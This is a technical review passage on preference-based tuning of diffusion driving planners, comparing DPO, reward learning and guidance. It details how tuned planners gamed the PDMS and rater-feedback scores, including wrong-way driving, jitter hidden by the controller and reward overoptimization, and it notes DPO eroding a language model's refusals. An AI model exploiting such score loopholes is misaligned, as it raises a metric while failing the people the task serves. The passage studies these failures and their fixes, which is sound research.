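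*PrefPI* compares DPO, FDPP and its own method on three robot tasks, using the same starting diffusion policy and the same number of labels for each. PrefPI's method aims to produce behaviour that the original policy almost never produces. In each round, a person selects the best of the policy's new trajectories. One branch of the policy then trains on that selection and another on all successful trajectories so far, and guidance amplifies the difference between the two branches. On a real robot arm, three rounds of 50 trajectories increased the height of the lift from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres.

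PrefPI changed behaviour more than DPO and FDPP on two of the three tasks. On the third, which rewarded a wider detour, FDPP produced wider detours and had higher task success than PrefPI. FDPP needed about twice as many trial runs. Each method used the same number of labels, collected on its own trajectories.

Neither study involves driving. *To Route or to Adapt?* tunes one driving planner both on a reward and with DPO, but it uses the reward-tuned planner's failures as rejected examples for DPO, so the two versions do not learn from the same information. The published scores for DPO, FDPP, TrajHF and M-Diffusion Planner come from different planners and tasks, so they are not a sound basis for ranking the methods.

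### Choosing a method

| Method | Data needed | Computation | Inspecting the objective | Changing the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | Light training, nothing extra at run time | Difficult, since it lies in the difference between two networks | New pairs and tuning, or a weighted combination of planners as in TORA |
| Learned reward and reinforcement learning | Pairs, and usually a simulator | Repeated sampling during training | Possible before tuning | Update the reward, then tune again |
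| Hand-written reward and reinforcement learning | No pairs; TrajHF needs recordings of the style | Repeated sampling during training | Easy to read, but side effects need testing | Tune again, or train an output layer for each style |
| Vector for each user | Pairs and a specially pretrained planner | Very light fitting, extra predictions at run time | Only through the trajectories it produces | Fit a new vector |
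| Guidance | Pairs for a preference model, or hand-written costs | No planner tuning, extra work at every denoising step | Possible, since the score is separate | Replace or reweight the score |

DPO is best suited to preferences that are stable, hard to write as a formula, and shared by everyone who will use the planner. It also suits a car with little computing time to spare, because the tuned planner runs as fast as the original. If the preference is just to drive more slowly, a hand-written cost function avoids the need to collect labels. If passengers want different driving styles, keeping the preference outside the shared weights avoids storing and testing a full planner for each passenger.

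A reward model is also easier to reuse. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) points out that a reward model can serve several rounds of tuning, while direct methods need preference data for each. A company that replaces its planner every few months could keep the reward model, provided it still scores the new planner's trajectories accurately. With DPO, the company could keep its preference pairs, but they would compare trajectories from an older planner.

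## How a tuned planner can score higher and drive worse

Preference labels and rewards both depend on a judge, and tuning moves a planner towards whatever the judge rates highly, including what it rates highly by mistake. Specification gaming means raising a score without serving what the score was meant to measure. It can happen without intent whenever the two differ.

For driving, the most detailed evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who compared published planners before and after optimisation. Most of the planners learned by reinforcement learning from PDMS or a similar reward, and none used DPO. Two, ReCogDrive and DiffusionDrive, are diffusion planners. The study is therefore evidence about the scores, and applies to DPO only where those scores are used to label the preference pairs.

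PDMS measures a simulated car's motion as a controller follows the plan. Bad driving can escape the score in three ways:

- The formula omits the behaviour altogether.
- A component stays the same across a whole passing range.
- The controller smooths a bad plan before the program measures it.

### Behaviour that the score omits

PDMS has no term for driving in the correct direction. To test the effect of this gap, Zhu and colleagues took trajectories that followed the route and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres, keeping the same speeds. They selected 42 pairs in which both versions passed the collision and road-departure gates, made nearly equal progress, and had identical scores for time-to-collision and comfort. The shifted versions drove an average of 8.80 metres against the lane direction, but their average PDMS differed from that of the originals by about 0.00002. With direction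 as an extra gate, they would have scored 0.797 lower.

This gap is harmless unless optimisation pushes planners into it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used PDMS as the reward for a diffusion planner in *ReCogDrive*, with an imitation loss to prevent collapse. In their own tests, PDMS rose from 86.8 to 89.6 out of 100, mostly because the car left the road less often and made more progress. They say reinforcement learning makes the trajectories safer and more comfortable, but the comfort score fell slightly, from 100 to 99.8.

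Zhu and colleagues measured more than PDMS. The table shows their results before and after optimisation, with scores from 0 to 1.

| Planner | PDMS | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
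| DiffusionDrive v1 → v2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

Heading jitter adds up how abruptly the direction of the plan changes from one half-second segment to the next:

$$D_{\mathrm{jitter}}=\sum_i\left|\theta_{i+1}-2\theta_i+\theta_{i-1}\right|,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the heading of segment $i$. A steady curve scores zero. A plan that switched between straight ahead and 8 degrees to the left at every waypoint would score about 1.7, close to the average for ReCogDrive-2B after tuning.

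These planners became worse only in some respects. When Zhu and colleagues rescored the same plans with EPDMS, which includes direction and lane keeping, ReCogDrive-2B still improved from 0.834 to 0.854 because fewer road departures outweighed its weaker lane keeping. DiffusionDrive's gain almost disappeared, with EPDMS rising only from 0.852 to 0.855, which could be due to chance. Its second version added reinforcement learning, but other changes between the two releases may also have contributed to the difference.

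The same gap affects methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as TOAD, which searches for a trajectory with a high predicted PDMS while the car is driving. In a set of difficult scenes, one round of search raised the top candidate's actual PDMS by 0.008 but lowered its direction score from 0.94 to 0.91. TOAD's normal selection rule, which penalises discomfort and distance from the original plan, preserved direction better.

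### Changes within a passing range

Only 410 of 291,504 combinations of planner and scene (0.14%) failed the comfort test in PDMS. Because almost every plan passes, optimising for PDMS barely rewards making a plan smoother.

PDMS also leaves many ties. DiffusionDrive v2 generates 800 candidates per scene, and in 274 of 450 difficult scenes more than one candidate had the highest PDMS. An average of 147 candidates tied for first in these scenes. Their heading jitter ranged from 0.43 to 7.29 radians, so PDMS alone can't be used to pick out the smooth ones.

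In closed-loop tests on nuPlan, reinforcement learning raised the score of Plan-R1, a planner that generates trajectories as tokens, from 0.855 to 0.889, but its average peak forward jerk also rose, from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³. The share of scenes that passed the comfort test hardly changed, so the comfort score alone would not have revealed the increase. The deterioration is mild, since NAVSIM's limit for the same quantity is 4.13 m/s³.

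One possible fix is to replace the pass mark with a continuous comfort score. Zhu and colleagues tried three such scores, and DiffusionDrive v2 kept 65% to 98% of its advantage over v1. A continuous score can distinguish between two rides that would both pass, but it still measures the car's motion after the controller has smoothed the plan.

### Plans that the controller smooths

The average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s² after tuning. The simulated car's peak forward acceleration rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². The plans became much rougher, but the controller filtered out most of the change.

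Zhu and colleagues tested how much PDMS responds to heading jitter by smoothing DiffusionDrive v2's plans, averaging each waypoint's position with those of its neighbours. This removed 70 to 74% of the jitter but changed the average PDMS by less than 0.01. In one scene, a visibly wavering plan scored 0.979, compared with 0.878 for the human driver.

The car itself may still move smoothly, and Zhu and colleagues accept that a planner and controller can work well together and that this is not a flaw in the benchmark. But the controller does not fix everything. The two-stage EPDMS test compares the simulated motions from successive plans, and ReCogDrive-2B's score for this consistency fell from 0.764 to 0.329 on the original scenes after reinforcement learning. Its total score went from 0.278 to 0.270, a change that could be due to chance, so this broader test no longer showed a gain from reinforcement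 learning.

### Why NoRD improved

NoRD improved on every measure in the table. It is a vision-language-action model that builds its plans from a fixed vocabulary of human-derived trajectories, which may prevent it from producing wavering plans. It also started with the lowest PDMS of the five, so it had more ordinary mistakes to correct. Zhu and colleagues mention both explanations but tested neither.

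NoRD's progress score rose by 0.091, even though its plans became slower and shorter, because more of them passed both safety gates. PDMS counts progress as zero when a plan fails either gate, and the share passing both rose from 81.7% to 92.3%. Among the plans that passed, average progress barely changed, from 0.846 to 0.847.

### When closed-loop testing reverses the gain

The planners then drove in 288 short scenes from WorldEngine, a simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves. Each planner replanned every half second for four seconds, while other traffic repeated its recorded movements. Zhu and colleagues ran every scene with two execution interfaces, which turn the plan into motion in the simulator. One used NAVSIM's controller and a simple model of a car. The other, called playback, set the car's position and speed to exactly what the planner had planned.

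| Planner | PDMS with controller | PDMS with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
| TOAD, without → with search | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

Tuning produced a large gain for Qwen-Drive and both sizes of ReCogDrive with the controller, but a large loss with playback. With the controller, Qwen-Drive left the road in 66 scenes before tuning and 27 after. With playback, the count rose from 26 to 111. NoRD and TOAD improved with both interfaces.

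The reversal seems to depend on repeated replanning. When Qwen-Drive had to follow its first plan to the end, switching from the controller to playback changed the tuned planner's score by only 0.005. With replanning under playback, each plan's early speed becomes the car's actual speed and feeds into the next plan. In an earlier set of 287 playback runs, 83% of the tuned planner's plans slowed down between half a second and one second ahead, but the next plan usually raised the speed for that same moment, by 2.2 m/s on average. In one scene the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road.

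Playback is less realistic than the controller, because a real car cannot jump to whatever speed its planner requests. The reversal therefore does not mean that ReCogDrive would drive off real roads. It does show that an improvement can depend on one particular controller. ReCogDrive's reward came from a simulator that included that same controller. Zhu and colleagues chose the scenes from another planner's failures and tested only one trained copy of each planner, so the size of the reversal may differ in ordinary driving. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) also warn that the choice of controller can hide a planner's weaknesses, and recommend that papers report which controller they used.

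### Two loopholes in the rater feedback score

Human ratings can cover things that PDMS omits, but scoring plans that nobody has rated still requires a formula. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports two loopholes in using RFS as a reward. The paper's system, DIAL, tunes a flow-matching planner by reinforcement learning, not DPO.

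The first loophole is that RFS scores the plan only at 3 and 5 seconds. A plan could swerve into the next lane at 4 seconds and return by 5 without lowering its score. *Outcome-Guided Distillation* (2026), which also bases a training objective on RFS, uses the same two times.

Second, RFS takes the best match among the rated trajectories. A planner can learn to match whichever highly rated trajectory is easiest to reproduce in each training scene, which may teach it little about new scenes. RFS also takes the maximum separately at each moment, so a plan can match one trajectory at 3 seconds and another at 5, a combination that no rater judged.

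Lu and colleagues closed the first loophole by scoring the plan at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds. For the second, they replaced the maximum with a weighted sum. At each moment $a$, the reward is

$$\tilde R_a=\sum_p\frac{e^{\tau y_p}}{\sum_q e^{\tau y_q}}\,y_p\,d_{p,a},$$

where $y_p$ is the rating of trajectory $p$, $d_{p,a}$ is 1 inside its trust region and decays outside, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high ratings. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the planner cannot change them by moving towards an easier trajectory.

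Suppose three well-separated trajectories are rated 9, 6 and 4. Under ordinary RFS, matching the first earns 9 and matching the second earns 6. With $\tau=0.3$, the rewards become about 5.5 and 1.5, which makes the second trajectory a much worse substitute for the first. The disadvantage is that this also penalises good alternatives. If the second trajectory were rated 8, matching it would earn about 3.0, compared with 4.6 for the first.

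The next table shows each version's best score on 100 held-out driving sequences, measured with ordinary RFS. The planner scored 7.70 before reinforcement learning.

| Training reward | Held-out RFS |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RFS | 7.99 |
| Five time points | 7.97 |
| Weighted sum, τ = 1 | 8.15 |
| Both changes, τ = 1 | 8.13 |
| Both changes, τ = 0.3 | 8.21 |
| Five time points, equal weights | 7.83 |

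The weighted sum seems to account for the improvement. The extra time points made no clear difference, but this test was unlikely to detect one because ordinary RFS measures only two time points. Lu and colleagues also picked each version's best checkpoint on the same 100 sequences, so score differences of a few hundredths mean little.

With either repair, the score still doesn't vary within the trust regions that Xu and colleagues defined, so a plan could pass a cyclist up to a metre closer than the rated trajectory without losing any points.

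DPO avoids both loopholes if it trains directly on the rated trajectories. The raters saw each path as a whole, and training on pairs of these paths doesn't require a formula to extend the ratings to new plans.

### Does DPO escape by having no reward model?

*RealDPO* (2025), which uses real data as the preferred examples for a diffusion model, claims more broadly that DPO avoids biases that learned reward models can introduce. Lai and colleagues likewise list exploitable flaws in the reward model among the drawbacks of the older approach.

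Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained reward models on labels from a fixed "gold-standard" model that stood in for people. Optimising too hard against the trained reward models lowered the gold-standard score. Reinforcement learning can find outputs that the reward model overrates, because it keeps generating new outputs and rewarding those that score well. DPO does not search this way when its pairs are fixed, but it does when the planner repeatedly generates new pairs for the same judge to label.

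DPO also has a weakness of its own, because its implicit reward comes from a limited set of preference pairs and can be wrong outside them. Any such error directly changes what the model generates. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this on language models that summarise Reddit posts. They trained models of three sizes with seven values of β, using DPO and two related losses, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries.

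Quality first rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference model. With weak constraints, the best results came after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. A formula from the earlier work on reward models also fitted these results well:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ fitted to the data. In this formula, quality peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, and the entire gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger models deteriorated less, as did models trained with IPO, a loss that aims for a fixed margin between the two outputs. Correcting for a bias towards long summaries did not solve the problem. Nor did the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference labels predict which DPO models wrote better summaries, so it is a poor guide to when to stop.

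They argue that this happens because many models can reach the same loss. Suppose a reference planner yields in 40% of samples, goes first in 59% and mounts the kerb in 1%, and two raters disagree about whether yielding is better than going first. The DPO loss is at its minimum if nothing changes, but it is equally low if yielding falls to 4%, going first falls to 5.9%, and the planner mounts the kerb in the other 90.1%. Both labelled manoeuvres have become ten times less likely, so their log ratios are still equal. Mounting the kerb appears in no pair, so the loss does not penalise the increase.

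Later evidence from language models is less pessimistic. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports no consistent sign of reward hacking over repeated rounds of DPO, based on largely stable scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and truthfulness. Those scores are good evidence that the models kept their general abilities, but such tests could miss ways the models exploited the particular reward.

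In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) applied a flow-matching version of Diffusion-DPO to points on a curved surface. The labels favoured two bumps on the surface. A point with the right horizontal position could count as preferred even if it lay above or below the surface, much as a trajectory can have a desirable endpoint but be impossible to drive.

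| Training | In the preferred region | On the surface |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 1 | 92.0% | 0% |
| DPO, β = 10 | 76.7% | 3.2% |
| DPO, β = 100 | 43.4% | 88.2% |
| DPO, β = 1, plus imitation of preferred points | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| Imitation of preferred points alone | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| ThermoDPO, β = 1 | 92.7% | 92.2% |

With a low β, DPO met the preference almost perfectly but produced no valid points. Raising β kept points on the surface but lost most of the improvement in meeting the preference. Imitating the preferred points kept points on the surface and met the preference, with or without DPO.

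ThermoDPO, the researchers' repair, adds a third term to the DPO loss:

$$L=\tau\log\left(1+e^{\left[(e^w_\theta-e^w_{\mathrm{ref}})-(e^l_\theta-e^l_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]/\tau}+e^{(1-t)^2e^w_\theta/\tau}\right).$$

Here $t$ is the noise level from 0 to 1, $\tau=t/\beta$, and the errors are those in the flow-matching version of Diffusion-DPO. Without the last term, this is the DPO loss multiplied by $\tau$. The last term grows when the model becomes less accurate on the preferred example.

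In the earlier example of denoising errors, two tuned planners had the same DPO loss, although one had become worse at denoising both trajectories. With $t=0.2$ and $\beta=1$, ThermoDPO gives the planner that got worse a loss of 0.62 and the other 0.53.

Han and colleagues also tuned an image model on pairs chosen for accurate text in the image. At the sampler's stronger guidance setting, DPO raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.70, but the prompt-following score fell from 0.63 to 0.46 and the predicted human-preference score fell from 8.68 to 6.83. Imitating only the preferred images raised all three, to 0.74, 0.70 and 9.59. Labelling pairs only for text accuracy was therefore not enough to cause the damage, and the DPO loss must have contributed. At a weaker guidance setting, DPO did much better, raising text accuracy from 0.36 to 0.93 and the human-preference score from 5.38 to 7.18, while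 prompt following fell slightly.

Other image research has also found that the loss can improve while the outputs get worse. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that plain Diffusion-DPO can widen the gap between preferred and rejected images while lowering image quality. A stronger KL penalty may only delay the problem. In reinforcement learning on image models, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found similar reward gaming with and without the penalty once the models reached similar rewards. Adding a second reward for human preference kept the images richer and more natural.

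Han and colleagues expect this kind of drift to be more dangerous in robots than in images, but did not test robots. The closest evidence for planners is the earlier finding that diffusion policies can lose their original skill when preference training has no imitation term.

### Pairs that inherit the score's omissions

Removing the reward model also doesn't fix flaws in the metric used to rank the pairs. If that metric is PDMS, the preference labels should reflect its omissions. This is an inference from how PDMS and DPO work, since Zhu and colleagues did not test a planner tuned with DPO.

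Suppose one plan stays in its lane with progress of 0.8, and another uses the oncoming lane with progress of 0.9. If both get full marks on everything else, they score 0.917 and 0.958, so the wrong-way plan is labelled as preferred. The average gap in the 42 matched pairs is 0.00002, which is negligible as a reward, but a strict ranking would turn even a gap that small into a full preference label.

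The controller creates a similar problem. PDMS scores the simulated car's motion, while the DPO loss raises the probability of the plan itself. If the controller smooths out a wavering plan, that plan could become the preferred trajectory, and a full diffusion planner would then learn the wavering along with whatever made the plan score well. A planner that chooses from fixed human trajectories, as DriveDPO does, has fewer opportunities to learn wavering.

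Existing systems have some protection, because both DriveDPO's target and the reward Chen and colleagues designed for EMPlan favour plans close to the human's path. If DriveDPO's distances are in metres, shifting a plan 3.5 metres sideways at all eight waypoints cuts its target probability by 63%, far more than the extra progress in the example would raise it. Favouring the human's path helps when the human drove in the correct lane, but it also penalises good plans that differ from the human's.

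A practical advantage of fixed pairs is that designers can check them before training. They can measure direction, lane keeping and jitter separately for the preferred and rejected trajectories. If the preferred trajectories have more jitter on average, DPO may train the planner to jitter more, so designers can remove or relabel the pairs responsible.

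## How a planner can learn too narrow a preference

A planner can learn the wrong preference even when every label is correct, because a finite set of correct labels usually fits several different preferences. In narrow preference capture, the planner learns a feature that happens to separate the labelled pairs, or a preference specific to a few raters or scenes, instead of the one the raters meant to convey. Specification gaming, by contrast, starts with a flawed score, so someone has to correct the label if, for example, PDMS ranks a wrong-way plan first. Relabelling the same pairs does not fix narrow preference capture when the labels are already correct, so the training data needs different pairs.

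### Correct labels that fit two preferences

Suppose a planner learns to overtake cyclists from pairs that all look alike. The preferred trajectory passes at 5 metres per second and leaves a gap of 2 metres. The rejected one passes at 8 metres per second and leaves 1 metre. The raters care only about the gap, but two scores explain their choices:

$$r_{\text{slow}}=-v,\qquad r_{\text{gap}}=3g,$$

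where $v$ is the speed in metres per second and $g$ is the gap in metres. The preferred trajectory leads by 3 points under either score, so both scores give the label a probability of 95% and a loss of 0.049. So does any weighted average of the two. A million more pairs of this kind would not help. Nor would a test on held-out pairs from the same source, because both scores would pick the right trajectory every time.

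A pair in which one trajectory is slower and the other leaves a wider gap distinguishes $r_{\text{slow}}$ from $r_{\text{gap}}$. For example, if one trajectory passes at 5 metres per second with a 1-metre gap and the other at 8 metres per second with a 2-metre gap, the first scores 3 points higher under $r_{\text{slow}}$ and 3 points lower under $r_{\text{gap}}$. If raters might care about both features, pairs with equal speeds but different gaps show how much the gap matters by itself.

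Without such pairs, what the planner learns depends on the details of training, and a diffusion planner may well learn mainly about speed. Diffusion-DPO uses squared errors over all the waypoints. After four seconds, the two trajectories in the original pair are 12 metres apart lengthways but at most 1 metre apart sideways. Over eight waypoints, the difference in speed accounts for at least 98% of the squared distance between them, unless normalisation changes the proportions. A planner that learned only to slow down would drive slowly even on empty roads and might still pass cyclists at 1 metre.

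### Causal confusion in learned rewards

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, the year before DPO appeared. Causal confusion means relying on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not cause it. They used three simulated robot-arm tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch. They added random actions to an expert policy to get trajectories of varying quality, then labelled pairs of trajectories using the task's true reward. They trained a network to learn a reward from 52,326 pairs, then used reinforcement learning to train a policy on the learned reward.

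| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy a higher score than the better one, so the fault was in the reward, which reinforcement learning had optimised successfully. In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face. The network learned to reward a low signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of a short distance, so moving the spoon behind the person's head scored even higher than feeding them. In the reaching data, high rewards were slightly correlated with fast joint movement, and the trained arm folded up and spun.

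Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint velocities, greatly improved reaching. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward depends on.

Two further results are relevant to collecting driving labels. When the simulated rater skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high but the policy became much worse. Seneviratne and colleagues similarly dropped their "both bad" answers. In the other experiment, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model, and success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A driving planner would have the same difficulty if raters could see that a pedestrian was looking at a phone but the planner received only the pedestrian's position.

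These experiments used synthetic labels and reinforcement learning, so they are indirect evidence about DPO. DPO is less likely to produce something as odd as the spinning arm when it trains on fixed pairs. But it fits the same Bradley-Terry model to the same kind of labels, which are just as ambiguous.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the problem reward confusion and relates it to goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. In the game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end during training, and agents can learn to run right instead of to get the coin. DPO trains the reward and the policy as a single network, so it would be hard to tell reward confusion from goal misgeneralisation.

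### A bias towards slow motion

*DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) describes a real counterpart to "prefer slow", found when applying DPO to a flow-matching model that generates video. Raters compared two five-second clips made from the same prompt. They often chose the calmer clip because the model produced fewer distorted limbs and less flicker when little was moving. Their judgements were reasonable, but DPO taught the model to generate less movement.

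The next table shows results on 419 prompts that describe people in motion. Higher is better in every column.

| Training | Amount of motion | Visual quality | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 83.7 | 0.112 | 0.261 |
| Ordinary DPO | 72.6 | 0.172 | 0.355 |
| Pairs with matched motion | 80.0 | 0.152 | 0.347 |
| Matched motion, one label per second | 84.7 | 0.179 | 0.359 |

Anyone who looked only at the last two columns would have called ordinary DPO a success.

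To match the motion within a pair, Wu and colleagues partly noised a real video twice, with different noise each time, and had the model denoise both copies. Both copies kept enough of the original to share its overall movement, so the two clips differed mainly in detail. This restored most of the motion but lost some of the improvement in quality, which they attribute to less varied pairs. Labelling each second of video separately recovered that improvement with a third as many labelled clips. In over 60% of the pairs, each clip was better in at least one segment.

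The same technique could produce pairs for a diffusion planner. Two denoised copies of a partly noised recording should have the same manoeuvre and roughly the same speed, while their clearance can vary. However, a plan of 24 numbers has much less detail than a video, so the copies might be nearly identical.

Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026), in *Seeing Through Preferences*, build matched pairs for image models without collecting more labels. They start from an image that a person preferred, alter it in controlled ways, and treat the altered copies as rejected. They use reward models to remove copies that score too close to the original and to help select a varied set from the rest. They argue that comparing two similar images isolates the detail a person cared about, which is hard to identify from two very different images. The method relies on the alterations making the image worse.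 This is less safe to assume for trajectories, since moving a recorded path 30 centimetres further from a cyclist might improve it.

### When preferred trajectories become less likely

Even with unambiguous labels, DPO can lower its loss while the planner becomes less likely to produce the preferred trajectories. The earlier worked example had a scaling factor of 5 and a loss of 0.313, and the planner had improved on the preferred trajectory. Suppose instead that the error on the preferred trajectory rises from the reference planner's 0.90 to 1.00, and the error on the rejected one rises from 1.00 to 1.40. The argument of the sigmoid is

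$$5\times\left[(0.90-1.00)+(1.40-1.00)\right]=1.5,$$

and the loss is $-\log\sigma(1.5)=0.201$. This is lower than 0.313, although the planner is now worse at denoising both trajectories.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in language models in *Unintentional Unalignment* and call it likelihood displacement. When they trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. In a larger experiment, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

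They trace the effect to pairs that look alike inside the network. Let $H^w$ be the sum of the network's internal vectors as it processes the preferred answer, and $H^l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The preferred answer is more likely to lose probability when

$$H^w\cdot H^l-\lVert H^w\rVert^2$$

is high. Removing the pairs with high values prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding an imitation term.

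*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average likelihood of preferred answers fell on a test set as well as on the training pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* suggests that interference between pairs may be a cause, since an update on one pair also changes the probability of similar answers in other pairs. Interference cannot be the only cause, because Razin and colleagues saw the effect with a single prompt.

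Preventing displacement does not guarantee a better model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) introduces a loss that consistently reduced displacement. Models trained with this loss were slightly better at coding than those trained with DPO, worse on science and mathematics questions, and otherwise about the same.

**Evidence from diffusion models.** *Diffusion-SDPO* shows the same pattern in image models, where the denoising errors on preferred and rejected images both rose as the gap between them widened. The explanation resembles the one for language models. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two errors, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of the push away from the rejected image, which is 1 in ordinary DPO. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the preferred error by about

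$$-\eta\left(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-\lambda\,g_w\cdot g_l\right).$$

The error on the preferred trajectory rises whenever $\lambda\,g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the gradient for the rejected trajectory is large.

The remedy is to reduce $\lambda$ at each step to

$$\lambda_{\text{safe}}=\frac{(1-\mu)\lVert g_w\rVert^2}{g_w\cdot g_l},$$

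with a limit of 1, where $\mu$ is a safety margin between 0 and 1. If $g_w\cdot g_l$ is zero or negative, $\lambda$ stays at 1. For example, with $g_w=(1,0)$ and $g_l=(2,1)$, the product is 2 and ordinary DPO raises the preferred error by $\eta$. With $\mu=0.6$, $\lambda$ falls to 0.2 and the error drops by $0.6\eta$. To save computation, the method uses gradients with respect to the network's output instead of its weights, so the protection is approximate.

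On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this change raised Diffusion-DPO's score on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, from 0.17 to 0.62, with almost no extra training time. Simply imitating the preferred images scored 0.66. On the larger SDXL model, imitation scored 0.85, below the untuned model's 0.90, while Diffusion-DPO with the change scored 1.03. So the rejected examples were useful on SDXL but made little difference on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

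Jiang and colleagues avoid pushing the model away from rejected images during training. They train one copy of the model to imitate preferred images and another to imitate rejected ones, then add the difference between the two copies' predictions to the original model's prediction during sampling. A planner using this method would have to run three networks.

In the FKPD experiments, robot policies tuned without a penalty behaved the same way. Displacement might also explain why VL-DPO's displacement error rose after DPO alone, but the error would also rise if the planner had switched to different, equally good trajectories.

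Matched pairs may cause displacement, because two trajectories that differ only in their gap are similar, and similar pairs are the most likely to cause it. Wu and colleagues also suspect that their motion-matched pairs could drive the model away from real data. But Razin and colleagues found that overlap in wording was a poor guide to which pairs caused displacement, so trajectories that look alike need not be harmful. A sensible compromise is to train on matched pairs while adding an imitation term or limiting how far the model is pushed away from the rejected trajectory.

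### Losing acceptable alternatives

A planner that could either pass a parked van or wait behind it may end up doing only one. Most research on this loss of variety concerns images, and those studies report conflicting effects of Diffusion-DPO.

*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* argues that Diffusion-DPO spreads its probability too widely, and attributes blurred, diluted images to this. With many samples from the reference model, the Diffusion-DPO gradient matches that of a forward KL divergence from the ideal tuned model, which penalises leaving out anything the ideal model would produce. Yet Jiang and colleagues saw a small model lose whole clusters of points, and *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that variety and image quality gradually decline during DPO training. These findings can all be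 true, because the theoretical result assumes many samples, while the losses occurred in long training on a limited set of pairs.

The proposed alternative, DMPO, reverses the KL divergence. If $u$ is the preferred example's lead in implicit reward, the loss for a pair is

$$\sigma(u)\log\frac{\sigma(u)}{1-a}+\sigma(-u)\log\frac{\sigma(-u)}{a},$$

where $a$ is a small constant. The loss is lowest at $u=\log((1-a)/a)$, which is 6.9 for $a=0.001$, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the lead grows. A finite target should discourage overfitting, but it does not stop both examples from becoming less likely. In the *Diffusion-SDPO* experiments, the error on preferred images drifted upwards under DMPO too.

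*SEE-DPO* (2024) adds a reward for variety, measured by entropy. With strength $\gamma$, the best model becomes

$$\pi^*(x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{1/(1+\gamma)}\,e^{r(x)/(\beta(1+\gamma))},$$

so the reference model's common and rare outputs become more nearly equal. To measure variety, the researchers generated ten images per prompt and calculated how far their pixels differed from a base image. The untuned model scored 0.375. D3PO, which trained on fresh samples ranked by a reward model, reduced this to 0.246, and the entropy term brought it back to 0.305. Diffusion-DPO, trained on a much larger set of human-labelled pairs, hardly changed it, at 0.374, and the entropy term raised it to 0.430. DPO therefore does not always reduce variety. Pixel differences are also a crude measure, since distorted images can differ a lot.

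The entropy term could be dangerous in a planner. Suppose the reference planner yields in 40% of samples, goes first in almost 60% and mounts the kerb in one in 10,000. With $\gamma=3$, the value used for Diffusion-DPO, and equal rewards for all three manoeuvres, the formula implies that the trained planner would mount the kerb in 5.6% of samples. An imitation term preserves variety without promoting manoeuvres that human drivers avoid.

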